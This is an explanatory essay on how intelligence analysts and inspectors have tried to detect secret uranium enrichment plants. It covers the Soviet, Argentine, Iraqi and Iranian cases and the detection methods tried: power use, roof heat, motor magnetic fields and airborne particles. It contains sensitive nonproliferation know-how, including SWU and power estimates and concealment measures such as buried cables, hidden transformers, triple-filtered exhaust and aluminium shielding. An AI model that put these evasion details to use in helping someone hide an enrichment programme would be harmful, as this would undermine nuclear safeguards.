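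By 1964 the Americans had their own evidence that centrifuges were practical. The National Security Archive, drawing on Kemp's research, reports that a team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant, built and operated a set of connected centrifuges within 15 months. The design came from the Soviet Union, where engineers had a head start of several years.

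Few people could have made this connection. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had ever held a security clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for diffusion, according to Burr. The Oak Ridge engineers' March 1964 review of foreign centrifuge programmes covered only non-Communist countries. The CIA had attended the February 1960 briefing, but the analysts who estimated Soviet production may have known little about what centrifuges could do.

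Although the agencies missed the change to centrifuges, they at first overestimated Soviet production. Their 1961 forecast for the following five years was some 17 tonnes of HEU a year too high, while the first large centrifuge plant could make only about 3.6 tonnes a year at 200 SWU per kilogram. By 1971, the centrifuges at Verkh-Neyvinsk alone could make about 24 tonnes a year, and an estimate based on electricity use that assumed gaseous diffusion would have missed nearly all of it.

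### Kemp's argument and the traces that remain

Kemp argues that the centrifuge ended the period in which enrichment plants could be detected by their size. Citing the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, he thinks nearly all states could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or export-controlled equipment. He estimates that a plant for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Because such a plant is also so hard to detect, he concludes that technology controls are inadequate and that governments may need to concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons.

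The Oak Ridge studies support him on detection, though with more reservations about poorer countries. The Soviet case supports him less directly than it may seem. The plant was very large, with 700,000 centrifuges, and the Americans knew the site well. They missed the change because the huge electricity load from diffusion hid the modest load from the centrifuges and seemed to explain everything they saw. A country with no diffusion plant would have no such load to hide its centrifuges, although a centrifuge plant drawing 200 kW would hardly need one.

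One reply to Kemp is that even a small plant needs uranium. In 1964 Levin and colleagues thought that adequate inspection would probably prevent secret enrichment in a country without its own ore. This seriously limits secrecy, but only if inspectors have access and the country does not mine uranium. In 1960 they had also pointed out that the plant's 25 tons a year was small enough for a country with a nuclear power programme to divert unnoticed.

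The uranium must also be converted to a gas, uranium hexafluoride, before centrifuges can enrich it. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released*, proposed looking for the plants that make this gas, because they may be easier to detect than the centrifuges. If some of the gas escapes, it forms fine particles of uranyl fluoride that air samplers might pick up at a distance. Habib examined whether centrifuges could instead be detected by the electromagnetic radiation from their motors.

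These proposals show that a small programme could in principle be detected, but in practice they have not replaced what analysts lost. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a review of such methods, reports that nobody has yet deployed a robust system and attributes this to high costs, the limits of existing detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertain signal strength. A particle in an air filter would also reveal much less about a plant's output than a diffusion plant's power supply did.

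Satellite photographs can still help analysts estimate the size of a centrifuge plant once they have found it. Habib's paper gives the example of Kahuta in Pakistan, where one-metre-resolution images show the production areas clearly enough to judge the scale of enrichment. To find a secret plant in such images, analysts would first need other information about roughly where to look.

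## Plants missed in Argentina and Iraq, and the search for other signs

In the 1980s Argentina and Iraq each built an enrichment plant that American intelligence failed to recognise. Instead of centrifuges, Argentina used gaseous diffusion and Iraq used electromagnetic separation, which needs even more electricity than diffusion for the same amount of enrichment. Argentina's plant was small enough for its load to pass unnoticed. Iraq's was designed to draw well over 100 MW, but its builders put the cables underground and the transformers indoors.

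### Argentina's announcement in 1983

On 18 November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the retired admiral who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, announced that the country had secretly enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. He said that a pilot plant had already operated near Bariloche, about 1,000 miles south-west of Buenos Aires, and that a larger plant at Pilcaniyeu, 60 km from Bariloche, would make 500 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year. He said the project had started in 1978, when the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors.

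Two weeks later, the CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) called this a "surprise announcement". The agency had seen no earlier sign that Argentina was seriously considering a diffusion plant and did not know how the country had obtained the technology. The Washington Post's *Buenos Aires Can Produce Nuclear Arms* (1983) described an embarrassing failure. Three weeks before the announcement, an intelligence source had said that Argentina could not use enriched uranium for a bomb "because they don't have a program for it".

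A special US National Intelligence Estimate of September 1982, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Argentina's Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falkland's Defeat* (1982), described Argentina as determined to reprocess plutonium and enrich uranium for itself. But Argentina's power reactors ran on natural uranium, and the CIA worried mainly about plutonium, which most countries had found the easier and cheaper route to a bomb. Analysts had made a similar assumption about China twenty years earlier.

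They may also have known about the site. The CIA's *Argentina* (1985) states that the existence of a "secret nuclear facility" at Pilcaniyeu "has been known since 1981", but does not say who knew. This is hard to reconcile with the surprise of 1983 unless people knew the site was secret and nuclear but not what it was for. The CIA had been in the same position in 1958 with Nizhnyaya Tura, but there it had a large power station to study.

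By 1985 the agency could describe the plant in detail, including its 1,840 stages and planned capacity of 15,000 to 20,000 SWU a year. The formula for separative work gives the same range for 500 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, if the tails are between 0.5% and 0.3%. The analysts assumed a specific energy use of 4,000 kWh per SWU, well above the usual 2,400, perhaps because they expected a small first plant to waste power. At that rate the finished plant would need 9.5 MW.

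That is about a hundredth of the supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk and a tenth of what analysts thought Lanzhou could receive. Charles Reeves's margin of error in the Urals was about sixteen times larger. Two generating plants at Pilcaniyeu could already supply 8.5 MW, so the enrichment plant needed little from the grid. A 750 MW hydroelectric station on the Limay River could easily have provided the rest.

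The plant's planned capacity was still enough to provide the separative work for about three bombs a year. It could not reach 90% enrichment in normal operation, but the CIA thought it could with about 700 more stages, or by feeding its product back through the same machines.

Someone who found the generators in 1985 and used them to estimate the plant's output would have overestimated it. At 4,000 kWh per SWU, 8.5 MW implies 18,600 SWU a year, but Argentina had not yet begun test runs of the full plant. The CIA expected leaking welds, broken barrier tubes and blockages, and did not expect the plant to be fully operational before 1987 or 1988. World Nuclear News' *Argentina inaugurates enrichment plant* (2015) dates the plant's first period of operation to 1983–1989.

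Argentina's purchases abroad might have been a better clue than its electricity use. According to the CIA, INVAP, the state-owned company that developed the enrichment process, had set up dummy companies to buy equipment and materials from several West European firms. President Reynaldo Bignone, though, told his Brazilian counterpart that Argentina had succeeded "without any external assistance".

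### Tarmiya's hidden power supply

An electromagnetic separator turns uranium into a beam of charged particles and sends it through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. Each machine handles very little uranium, and its magnets and high-voltage equipment use a lot of electricity. The United States built such machines during the Second World War and later declassified much of the technology.

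Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, traces Iraq's choice of method to a study it completed in 1981, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. The method was well documented, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and the machines had no parts that spun at high speed. Electricity was not a serious obstacle either. Davis and Kay (1992), who both took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq had cheap power and a great deal of hydroelectric capacity that sat unused much of the time.

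Iraq built its first production plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. A Yugoslav state company did the construction. According to *EMIS Procurement*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, the Iraqis explained the power supply with a cover story that the site would make heavy military equipment, using large machine tools that needed a lot of electricity. The company handed over each group of buildings as it finished them, and its staff could not go back inside.

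From above, the site did not look like a secret weapons plant. The Federation of American Scientists reports that it had no security fence and "no visible electrical capacity". It did not need its own fence because the whole area was a military exclusion zone. Inspectors later discovered that a 30 kV underground cable supplied the site from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away.

Davis and Kay also describe the underground cable, but they add a 175 MW substation on the site itself, with more buried cables running from it to the main process building. If they are right, some of the electrical equipment was probably visible, and analysts either missed it or thought it belonged to a factory. Most of the transformers were hidden. About 130 of them, each rated at 1 MW, stood behind rows of doors in two buildings flanking the main one. At Lanzhou in 1963, by contrast, analysts could count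 the transformers beside the main building.

Tarmiya would have used far more electricity than a diffusion plant for the same amount of enrichment. At the intended performance, it would have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, which Davis and Kay considered enough for one or two bombs. That is about 2,900 to 5,800 SWU. If the plant had drawn 150 MW all year, it would have used 225,000 to 450,000 kWh per SWU, roughly 100 to 200 times as much as diffusion. The power supply may have been much larger than the plant needed, but even at 30 MW it would have used about 20 to 40 times as much as diffusion.

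An analyst who found the cable therefore could not have worked out from it how much the plant could make. A diffusion plant drawing 150 MW could do the separative work for about 100 bombs a year, while simple centrifuges using 350 kWh per SWU could do enough for about 700 with the same power. American analysts did consider Tarmiya a possible centrifuge plant during the war.

A meter on the cable might not have shown much either. When the bombing began in January 1991, only 8 of the 70 planned first-stage separators were running. If power use rose in proportion to the number of separators, they drew about 17 MW. By then they had made roughly 600 g of uranium enriched to an average of 4%.

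### What exposed the Iraqi programme

Early in the war, before anyone in Washington knew what Tarmiya was, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. Large air raids later destroyed Tarmiya and an unfinished copy of it at Ash Sharqat in northern Iraq.

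When UN inspectors reached Tarmiya after the war, Iraq told them the site was a transformer factory. The first team ruled out centrifuges and missiles, but the Iraqis had removed much of the equipment. The amount of power, the layout of the main building and the supporting utilities suggested electromagnetic separation. Electricity was useful evidence at this point because inspectors were inside the building and could see where the power went.

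During the first inspection, in May 1991, an Iraqi fled the country and described himself as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. His testimony made the two bombed sites much easier to understand. In May and early June, observers also saw the Iraqis repeatedly bury, dig up and move large circular objects near Tarmiya and Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research centre. The objects looked like the pole pieces of giant magnets.

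Inspectors tried to reach this equipment at a military base on 23 June, but the Iraqis kept them out for three days and emptied the site. On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another compound, at Fallujah, where the guards refused to let them in but allowed some of them to climb a water tower. From there they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Some of the inspectors drove 30 km around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men shot at them. Under heavy pressure from the UN, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes.

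By September, American officials had put together an outline of the programme from spy satellites, defectors and the inspections, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. None of these accounts mentions electricity as the clue that led anyone to the site.

Davis and Kay write that failing to consider electromagnetic separation was a major intelligence error, which independent experts and the IAEA also made. Most specialists thought the method was obsolete. Even after inspectors began to uncover the evidence, some found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on it. An analyst who had ruled out the enrichment method that uses the most electricity would have had little reason to search for a hidden supply of 150 MW.

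Iraq's purchases could also have revealed the programme. The separators at Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, which few companies made. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks reports that Iraq bought only about 40, in small orders from seven firms, and copied several of the designs. Iraq also bought more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for magnets from six European companies. Iraqi officials worried that their orders for specialised copper conductors would expose the programme, but the Finnish supplier apparently never became suspicious.

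### Heat from roofs and cooling towers

A plant's waste heat is harder to hide than its power cable, which can be buried. In his letter of November 1945, Igor Kurchatov had argued for putting the Soviet plutonium plant beside a lake so that steam from cooling towers would not reveal it. He preferred Lake Kyzyltash to the original site, a remote one near the Ufa River, where he expected the towers to hold water at about 80 °C and to steam heavily, especially in winter.

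Others had objected that enemy pilots could use the lake as a landmark, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape. Bukharin, who quotes the letter, considers secrecy the main reason for the move. Kurchatov was writing about reactors, but large diffusion plants have cooling towers too. At the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, steam from the towers was so clear in ordinary satellite pictures that Bernstein used it to judge the wind.

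In 1965 the CIA needed a spy plane to detect the heat at Lanzhou. Bernstein asked whether such heat could now be detected with commercial satellite images that cost a few hundred dollars each. The thermal camera on Landsat-5 recorded one value for each square of ground 120 m across. Each of Portsmouth's three process buildings covered 11 to 13 hectares, or only eight or nine of these squares. Landsat-7, launched in 1999, recorded squares 60 m across.

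Bernstein calculated that, with air at 60 °C under the ceiling and 4 °C outside, the machines alone would heat the roof to about 18 °C. On a summer day at 35 °C, the roof would be only about 6 °C warmer than the air, but the satellite could still detect that difference. In the two images Bernstein analysed, the roofs were about 11 to 12 °C warmer than the surrounding scene in February 1991 and 18 to 22 °C warmer in March 1994.

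Part of that warmth came from the sun, which can heat a roof by another 10 to 15 °C, so even an empty building would look warmer than the ground around it in daytime. A wind of 15 miles an hour could cool a roof by about as much. Neither image showed Portsmouth with all its machines off, so Bernstein had to calculate how much of the heat came from inside. Night images would be better evidence, although the outlines of the buildings are harder to find in them.

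The evidence for the partial shutdown at Portsmouth was weaker. The roof of the building where the operator had turned off 85 to 90% of the stages was cooler than the roof of the building that used the most power, by 0.6 °C in 1991 and 4 °C in 1994. The supplier's image processing could account for up to 2 °C of the difference, and an unnoticed change in how well one roof radiated heat could account for about another 2 °C.

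Bernstein listed five known diffusion plants that satellites might monitor in this way, which were Portsmouth and Paducah in the United States, Tricastin in France, and Lanzhou and Heping in China. Lanzhou covered only about six squares in a Landsat-5 image and was barely visible, but it would fill about 24 in a Landsat-7 image. Bernstein suggested using the images to prompt an inspection, prepare inspectors for a visit or reduce the number of visits. Many kinds of factory could have a hot roof, and Bernstein did not propose using the images to search for secret plants.

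An operator could also interfere with the measurement by adding insulation, changing the roof surface, placing cooling towers carefully or running other hot equipment nearby. Clouds were also a problem, and only 50 of about 200 archived images of Portsmouth from 1988 to 1998 were usable.

The main obstacle to detecting centrifuge plants by their heat was their small roofs. Bernstein assumed that a centrifuge plant would use about a tenth of the power of a diffusion plant with the same capacity and have about a tenth of the roof area. Its roof would then be about as warm as the diffusion plant's, but the plant would cover at most one pixel in a Landsat-5 image or four in a Landsat-7 image, and Bernstein wanted at least ten.

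A secret plant for one bomb a year would be smaller still. Habib estimated that it would cover 500 square metres, about a seventh of a single Landsat-7 thermal pixel. A thermal camera would need a resolution of about 7 m to fit ten pixels on the roof, and even then the image would show only a small, warm building. If the plant used 50 kWh per SWU, it would give off less than 60 watts of heat per square metre, far less than the 330 watts of sunlight per square metre that Bernstein assumed for Portsmouth in March.

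### Magnetic fields from centrifuge motors

A centrifuge motor runs on alternating current at an unusual frequency, which might help to distinguish it from ordinary machinery. Habib considered Pakistan's P-2 centrifuge, whose rotor turns about 1,000 times a second. If the motor had eight poles, as Habib assumed, its current would have a frequency of 4,000 hertz, 80 times that of a European power supply.

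Habib treated each motor winding as a loop of wire that carries a current. Within a few kilometres of such a loop, at this frequency, the magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. To test the model, Habib measured the field of a small computer fan up to 28 cm away and found that it fell off almost exactly as predicted. The measurements implied that the fan's motor had 600 turns of wire, and Habib counted between 550 and 650 after taking it apart.

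Centrifuge motors do not run in step, so their fields partly cancel. A plant with ten times as many machines therefore produces a field only about three times as strong, which increases the detection range by less than half. Lightning around the world produces constant background radio noise at these frequencies. Habib estimated the detection range using noise measurements from California and Colorado.

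| Centrifuges | Motors without a casing | 10 mm aluminium casing | 50 mm aluminium casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 m to 1.4 km | 40 to 100 m | under 10 m |
| 1,000 | 1 to 2.1 km | 70 to 150 m | under 10 m |
| 10,000 | 1.4 to 3.1 km | 100 to 220 m | under 10 m |

The columns for motors with casings are the realistic ones if the casing encloses the motor, as Habib thought it might. The aluminium tubes that North Korea had ordered, apparently for centrifuges, were 52 mm thick. Every 1.25 mm of aluminium reduces the field by almost two-thirds, so a 10 mm casing weakens it by a factor of about 3,000. Putting the plant underground makes little difference, because it would take about 36 m of wet soil to weaken the field as much as 1.25 mm of aluminium does.

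Habib also checked whether the motors left a trace on the power line that supplied them. Such a trace would have been especially useful because an analyst could have monitored the grid for it from a distance. The test used a motor running at 400 cycles a second, with an oscilloscope connected to the same supply about two feet away. Electrical noise increased across a wide range of frequencies, but there was no distinct signal at 400 cycles a second. Many other machines with the same kind of electronic drive could presumably produce similar noise.

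An inspector at the fence might use this method to check whether machines were running inside a suspicious building, but could not use it to find a plant at an unknown location in a country, or even in a large industrial district. Habib's test used a fan rather than a centrifuge, and no public trial at a working enrichment plant seems to have followed, even in the 2020s.

### Particles in the air

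Uranium particles can reveal an enrichment plant without any information about its power supply. Traces of uranium on a fur hat helped the CIA identify the Tomsk plant in the 1950s. Inspectors later used environmental samples in Iraq, and in 1996 the IAEA made sampling a regular inspection measure. Inspectors collect dust from surfaces at places they can visit and look for uranium that does not match what the state has declared.

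Finding a plant that inspectors have never visited is much harder. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) expressed confidence that sampling could help expose undeclared work at inspected sites, but said only that it "may" detect secret facilities elsewhere. Centrifuge plants are hard to detect this way because the gas inside the centrifuges is below atmospheric pressure, so if a pipe leaks, air flows in and very little uranium gets out.

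In 2008, Kemp proposed looking for conversion plants instead, partly because they handle the gas above atmospheric pressure. Air samples would have to be tested for uranyl fluoride, which does not occur naturally, because ordinary dust also contains uranium. Detecting uranyl fluoride far from any declared plant would suggest that someone was making centrifuge feed in secret.

Kemp imagined a conversion plant just large enough to supply one bomb a year. If it leaked as much as an American plant of the 1960s, it would release about 10 g of uranium hexafluoride a day. Kemp used a weather model to follow the resulting uranyl fluoride particles from an airport in Texas for sixteen days in January 2003. At 200 to 300 km, they would make up about one part per billion of the solid particles in city air. Many laboratory methods can detect other substances at that level, but Kemp could not identify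 one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride in a mixed sample.

The estimate also assumed that no other conversion plant in the region released the same compound and that the old American leak rate was realistic. Two years later, *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) reported measurements from three commercial plants. The last column of the table applies each rate to the 12.5 tonnes of uranium that the imagined plant would process in a year.

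| Conversion plant | Uranium released per tonne | Release for one bomb's feed |
|---|---|---|
| American plant, 1960s | 240 g | about 3 kg |
| Metropolis, United States | 16.45 g | about 210 g |
| Port Hope, Canada | 3.65 g | about 46 g |
| Pierrelatte, France (final step only) | 0.11 g | about 1.4 g |

These figures greatly weaken the 2008 result. Kemp described the Metropolis plant as notoriously leaky, but even it released only about a fifteenth of what the earlier estimate assumed. At that rate, the concentration at 200 to 300 km would be about 0.07 parts per billion, below the 0.1 that many laboratory methods can detect. Kemp thought a badly run plant such as Metropolis might be a fair model for one in a developing country. A secret plant could leak more if its builders were inexperienced, or less if they were careful about filters.

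The new data supported the decision to look for conversion plants. Kemp found that the British centrifuge site at Capenhurst released about 0.015 g of uranium for every 1,000 SWU. At that rate, a plant producing 5,000 SWU a year would release less than a tenth of a gram annually, several hundred times less than a conversion plant like Port Hope would release while making the feed for it. Kemp warned against generalising from a single site, and even within Capenhurst the oldest plant leaked about thirty times as much as the newest.

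Particle sampling is the only one of the three techniques that might find a site nobody had suspected. However, it would lead investigators to the conversion plant, which could be far from the centrifuges, and it would not show how much enriched uranium the centrifuges had made. Later laboratory experiments produced uranyl fluoride particles mostly less than 10 nanometres across, compared with the 50 to 600 nanometres that Kemp assumed for routine leaks. Size affects how far the particles travel and how quickly they settle on surfaces.

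Iraq had prepared for this kind of detection before the IAEA adopted it. At Tarmiya the Iraqis built a chemical plant to recover uranium from used separator parts, and FAS reports that they filtered its exhaust three times so that no trace would escape.

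## How Natanz and Fordow were found and what their electricity use shows

Iran secretly built a large centrifuge plant at Natanz, in the desert between Kashan and Isfahan, and later a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Other governments found both before either had begun to enrich uranium, so even perfect records of their electricity use up to then would have shown little beyond construction. Electricity became more useful after the sites were discovered, both to outsiders monitoring them and to attackers choosing what to target.

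### Natanz

Kemp told the MIT class that Iran's centrifuge programme began in 1985 and that American intelligence learned of it around 1991 by watching people who worked on it and on Pakistan's programme. But the Americans had not detected any centrifuges, and they could not yet have found the Natanz plant, because Iran did not start building it until about 2000.

The public first heard of the Natanz site on 14 August 2002 from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, the group's spokesman, Jafarzadeh (2002), placed the site beside the old road from Kashan to Natanz, across from the village of Deh-Zireh. He named the two construction companies and the front company that handled the project's business, and gave the front company's street address in Tehran. The cover story was a project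 to fight the spread of the desert. According to Jafarzadeh, guards had turned away the deputy governor-general of the province.

These details would have come from people or documents. Jafarzadeh did give a physical clue for the other site he revealed that day, a heavy-water plant near Arak, which he said was on a riverbank because it needed a lot of water. He gave no such clue for Natanz and did not mention its power supply.

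The group thought Natanz would make reactor fuel. Albright and Hinderstein (2002), in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, used the group's directions to find the site and bought commercial satellite images of it. They concluded that it might be an enrichment plant and was probably not a fuel factory. They thought centrifuges were the most likely method because of the nature of the buildings. The lack of a huge power supply could have helped them rule out diffusion, but they did not mention electricity either.

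In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the nuclear weapons specialist Jeffrey Lewis argues that the exiles were passing on second-hand information. He quotes a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs, who had heard from Western officials that reconnaissance images and information about Iranian purchases had made American analysts increasingly suspicious of Natanz for about a year. About six months before the article, the IAEA had received the site's exact coordinates, and a few of its staff had begun examining commercial satellite photographs.

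According to Hibbs's dates, the Americans knew of the site before the exiles' press conference. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, confirmed the six months, and a speaker at the Washington Institute also said that intelligence agencies had known of Iran's secret sites long before August 2002. American officials had an obvious motive to deny that the exiles had found the site first, but ElBaradei did not share that motive. Lewis also claims that someone leaked the American findings to the exiles, which is plausible but remains an inference.

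Lewis also thinks the United States had a source inside the network through which A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology. He cites a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, who reported that Urs Tinner, a member of the network, had secretly helped American intelligence identify Khan's customers.

Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003) reports that by then Iran had installed just over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant. The main plant, which would hold more than 50,000 machines, was not due to receive any until 2005.

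### Fordow

Once inspectors were visiting Natanz, Iran could not easily have made bomb material there unnoticed. A second secret plant was therefore "the obvious option", according to an unnamed official in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). American and allied intelligence services spent several years looking for one.

The first clue came in 2006, when the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near Qom, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Analysts trying to work out what the missiles were guarding then saw extensive digging in satellite images, according to Western officials quoted in the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*. They began to photograph the mountain more often, but it was still one of several suspect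 sites.

The digging did not show what Iran was building. Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, studied images from 2004, 2005 and 2009 and concluded that the site had started as one of Iran's many military tunnel complexes. The security consultant Roland Jacquard told TIME that some analysts thought the site might be a decoy, but that these doubts faded as the agencies shared information, including some from Iranian computers they had hacked. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, mentioned "covert operations into that area" but would not describe them or explain how the agency had concluded that the site was nuclear.

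The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* says that officials had high confidence only from early 2009 that the facility was an enrichment plant. That year Iran had been installing the equipment that centrifuges need. At the White House briefing, an official said the United States had waited to go public because such a building could have had many uses at a very early stage of construction.

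On 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to build a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to no more than 5%. American officials believed Iran had learned that the plant had been discovered. The United States, Britain and France briefed the IAEA on 24 September, according to an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop, and the three countries' leaders announced the discovery the next day.

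The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) reports that inspectors who visited a month later found space for about 3,000 centrifuges in sixteen cascades, or connected sets. Iran had laid the mounting pads, pipes and electrical cables but had connected none of them, and there were no centrifuges. A utilities building contained transformers and water chillers.

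Several governments had earlier given the IAEA extensive details of the plant's design, which matched what the inspectors saw. Satellites cannot photograph pipework inside a mountain, so these details must have come from people, documents or computers. *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, a set of American talking points, says that only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about the plant, so the source was probably close to them.

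Iran told the inspectors that Fordow was a backup site where it could keep enriching uranium if Natanz were bombed. It said its atomic energy organisation had received the tunnels in the second half of 2007. Other governments claimed design work had begun in 2006, the year satellite images showed construction resuming. The date mattered because Iran had announced in March 2007 that it would no longer report new plants at the design stage. The IAEA rejected this excuse regardless of the date, because Iran could not drop the obligation on its own.

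The number of centrifuges at Fordow was better evidence of the plant's purpose than its power supply was. Habib gives 1 to 3 SWU a year for the P-1, the Pakistani design from which Iran developed its first-generation machine, the IR-1. At that rate, 3,000 centrifuges would do 3,000 to 9,000 SWU a year, far less than the roughly 110,000 a large power reactor needs. Starting from natural uranium, the same work would produce enough enriched uranium for roughly 0.5 to 1.7 bombs a year, close to the one or two that American officials estimated.

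Fordow could also have started with enriched uranium from Natanz. Boyer calculated that a secret plant with 2,900 centrifuges, about the size of Fordow, could make enough HEU for one bomb in 140 days from about 1,900 kg of reactor-grade uranium hexafluoride, enriched to 3.5%. Natanz had made almost that much low-enriched hexafluoride, 1,763 kg, by the end of October 2009.

None of these accounts attributes either discovery to electricity data. Officials kept many of their methods secret, and an analyst may well have studied a substation or new power line. But the utilities building at Fordow would have been poor evidence of enrichment, because a military headquarters in a tunnel would also need transformers and chillers.

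The US National Security Agency also searched intercepted phone calls for the sound of spinning centrifuge rotors, according to *Nuclear Sleuthing* (Cusmariu, 2006), an article in the agency's internal newsletter. The agency had the soundtrack of a video that the Russians had allowed someone to make inside the Verkh-Neyvinsk plant. Its strongest tone was at 1,398 hertz, which corresponds to about 84,000 revolutions a minute. The agency used software to look for similar steady tones in the calls, but had found no convincing evidence by March 2006. The method would work only if somebody made a call from inside or very near a centrifuge hall.

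### How much power the two plants needed

Habib's figure of 200 watts per centrifuge is for the Pakistani P-2, a faster and more productive machine than the IR-1, so it is only a stand-in for the IR-1's power. Habib also cites an older figure of 100 kWh per SWU for centrifuges in general, which would imply only 11 to 34 watts for a machine that does 1 to 3 SWU a year. The 200-watt figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

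The last column of the table doubles the power to allow for cooling, ventilation, pumps and lighting. This is generous, since Habib puts the consumption of a whole plant with 1,000 P-2 machines at 200 kW. The figure for Natanz's planned size comes from the American government, and the numbers for November 2009 come from the IAEA.

| Plant | Centrifuges | At 200 W each | Doubled for the rest of the plant |
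|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, as designed | 3,000 | 0.6 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Natanz, machines enriching in November 2009 | 3,936 | 0.8 MW | 1.6 MW |
| Natanz, all machines installed by November 2009 | 8,692 | 1.7 MW | 3.5 MW |
| Natanz, at its planned size | 54,000 | 10.8 MW | 21.6 MW |

Even on the highest estimate, Fordow would have needed less power than a large American hospital, which uses about 2 MW on average. On the lowest estimate, it would have needed 34 kW, about as much as thirty American homes use.

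At its planned size, Natanz would have been a noticeable but unremarkable industrial customer. An aluminium smelter that makes 100,000 tonnes a year, which is small by modern standards, draws about 170 MW, eight times as much as Natanz would have. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* puts national consumption at about 332 billion kWh a year, an average of 38,000 MW. Natanz would have used less than a tenth of one percent of that, and Fordow about three thousandths of one percent. Subtracting ordinary consumption from total generation, as the CIA's economists did for the Urals, could not have revealed either plant.

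IAEA inspection records can be used to check how well a power-based estimate would have worked at Natanz. By Iran's figures, the plant took in 10,395 kg of uranium hexafluoride and produced 924 kg of enriched material between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009. If the product was 3.5% uranium-235, this required about 2,100 separative work units (SWU), or about 2,250 over a full year. Running 3,936 centrifuges at 200 watts each for a year takes 6.9 million kWh, so Natanz would have used about 3,100 kWh per SWU, more than a diffusion plant uses.

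Much of the result comes from the poor performance of Iran's early centrifuges, which averaged less than 0.6 SWU a year each, compared with 5 for the P-2 in Habib's paper. Some of it may also come from using the P-2's power draw for the IR-1, which needed less. If the IR-1 drew only 20 watts, the figure falls to about 310 kWh per SWU.

An analyst who measured 0.8 MW going into the centrifuges and assumed 100 kWh per SWU would have estimated that Natanz produced 69,000 SWU a year, about thirty times its actual output. That would be enough for nearly 13 bombs a year, but the plant's actual yearly output was less than half of what one bomb requires. It was reasonable to assume that any centrifuge plant uses little electricity per SWU, but here that assumption would have caused a much larger error than the CIA could have made by applying American efficiency to Soviet diffusion plants.

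The estimate would also have counted centrifuges that were not enriching uranium. On 2 November 2009, twelve cascades at Natanz were under vacuum but had no uranium in them. Centrifuges can spin and use electricity in this state. The inspectors instead weighed the material that went in and out, and their dust samples showed that enrichment had not gone above 4.4%.

The level of enrichment later became the main concern at Fordow. Iran had declared that the plant would enrich uranium to up to 5%, but it began making 60% material there in November 2022. The centrifuges would have drawn about the same power at either level.

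### Cutting the power in 2021 and 2025

Centrifuges use modest amounts of electricity, but they need a steady supply. A rotor spins close to the limit of what its material can stand. As it slows, it passes through speeds at which it vibrates strongly, so operators normally control the slowdown carefully. If the power fails suddenly, rotors can hit their casings, and debris from one machine can wreck others in the same cascade.

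On 11 April 2021 a blackout hit the whole Natanz site, and the emergency power supply failed too. According to a news report reposted by Law in Action, explosives had apparently destroyed the main equipment that distributed power at the site, which had a separate grid from the surrounding area. Iran called the blackout sabotage and blamed Israel.

The blackout damaged many of the older centrifuges in the underground hall but did not stop enrichment at Natanz for long. Within a week the IAEA confirmed that Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60% in the pilot plant above ground. This was the programme's most alarming advance up to that point, and an outsider who took the damaged power supply as a sign that the programme had stalled would have missed it.

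Israel attacked the power supply more thoroughly when it bombed Natanz on 13 June 2025. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reported within days that the attack had destroyed the electrical substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the backup generators. At first he saw no sign that bombs had hit the underground hall, but he warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges inside. Soon after, he told the BBC that the power loss had very probably damaged the centrifuges severely, if not destroyed them.

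Grossi could draw this conclusion without seeing the centrifuges. Inspectors had visited the hall regularly until the attack, so he knew how many machines it held and that they were running, and satellite images showed the ruined substation. On 17 June the IAEA added that further images showed direct hits on the underground halls, which made it harder to separate the effects of the power cut from those of the bombs.

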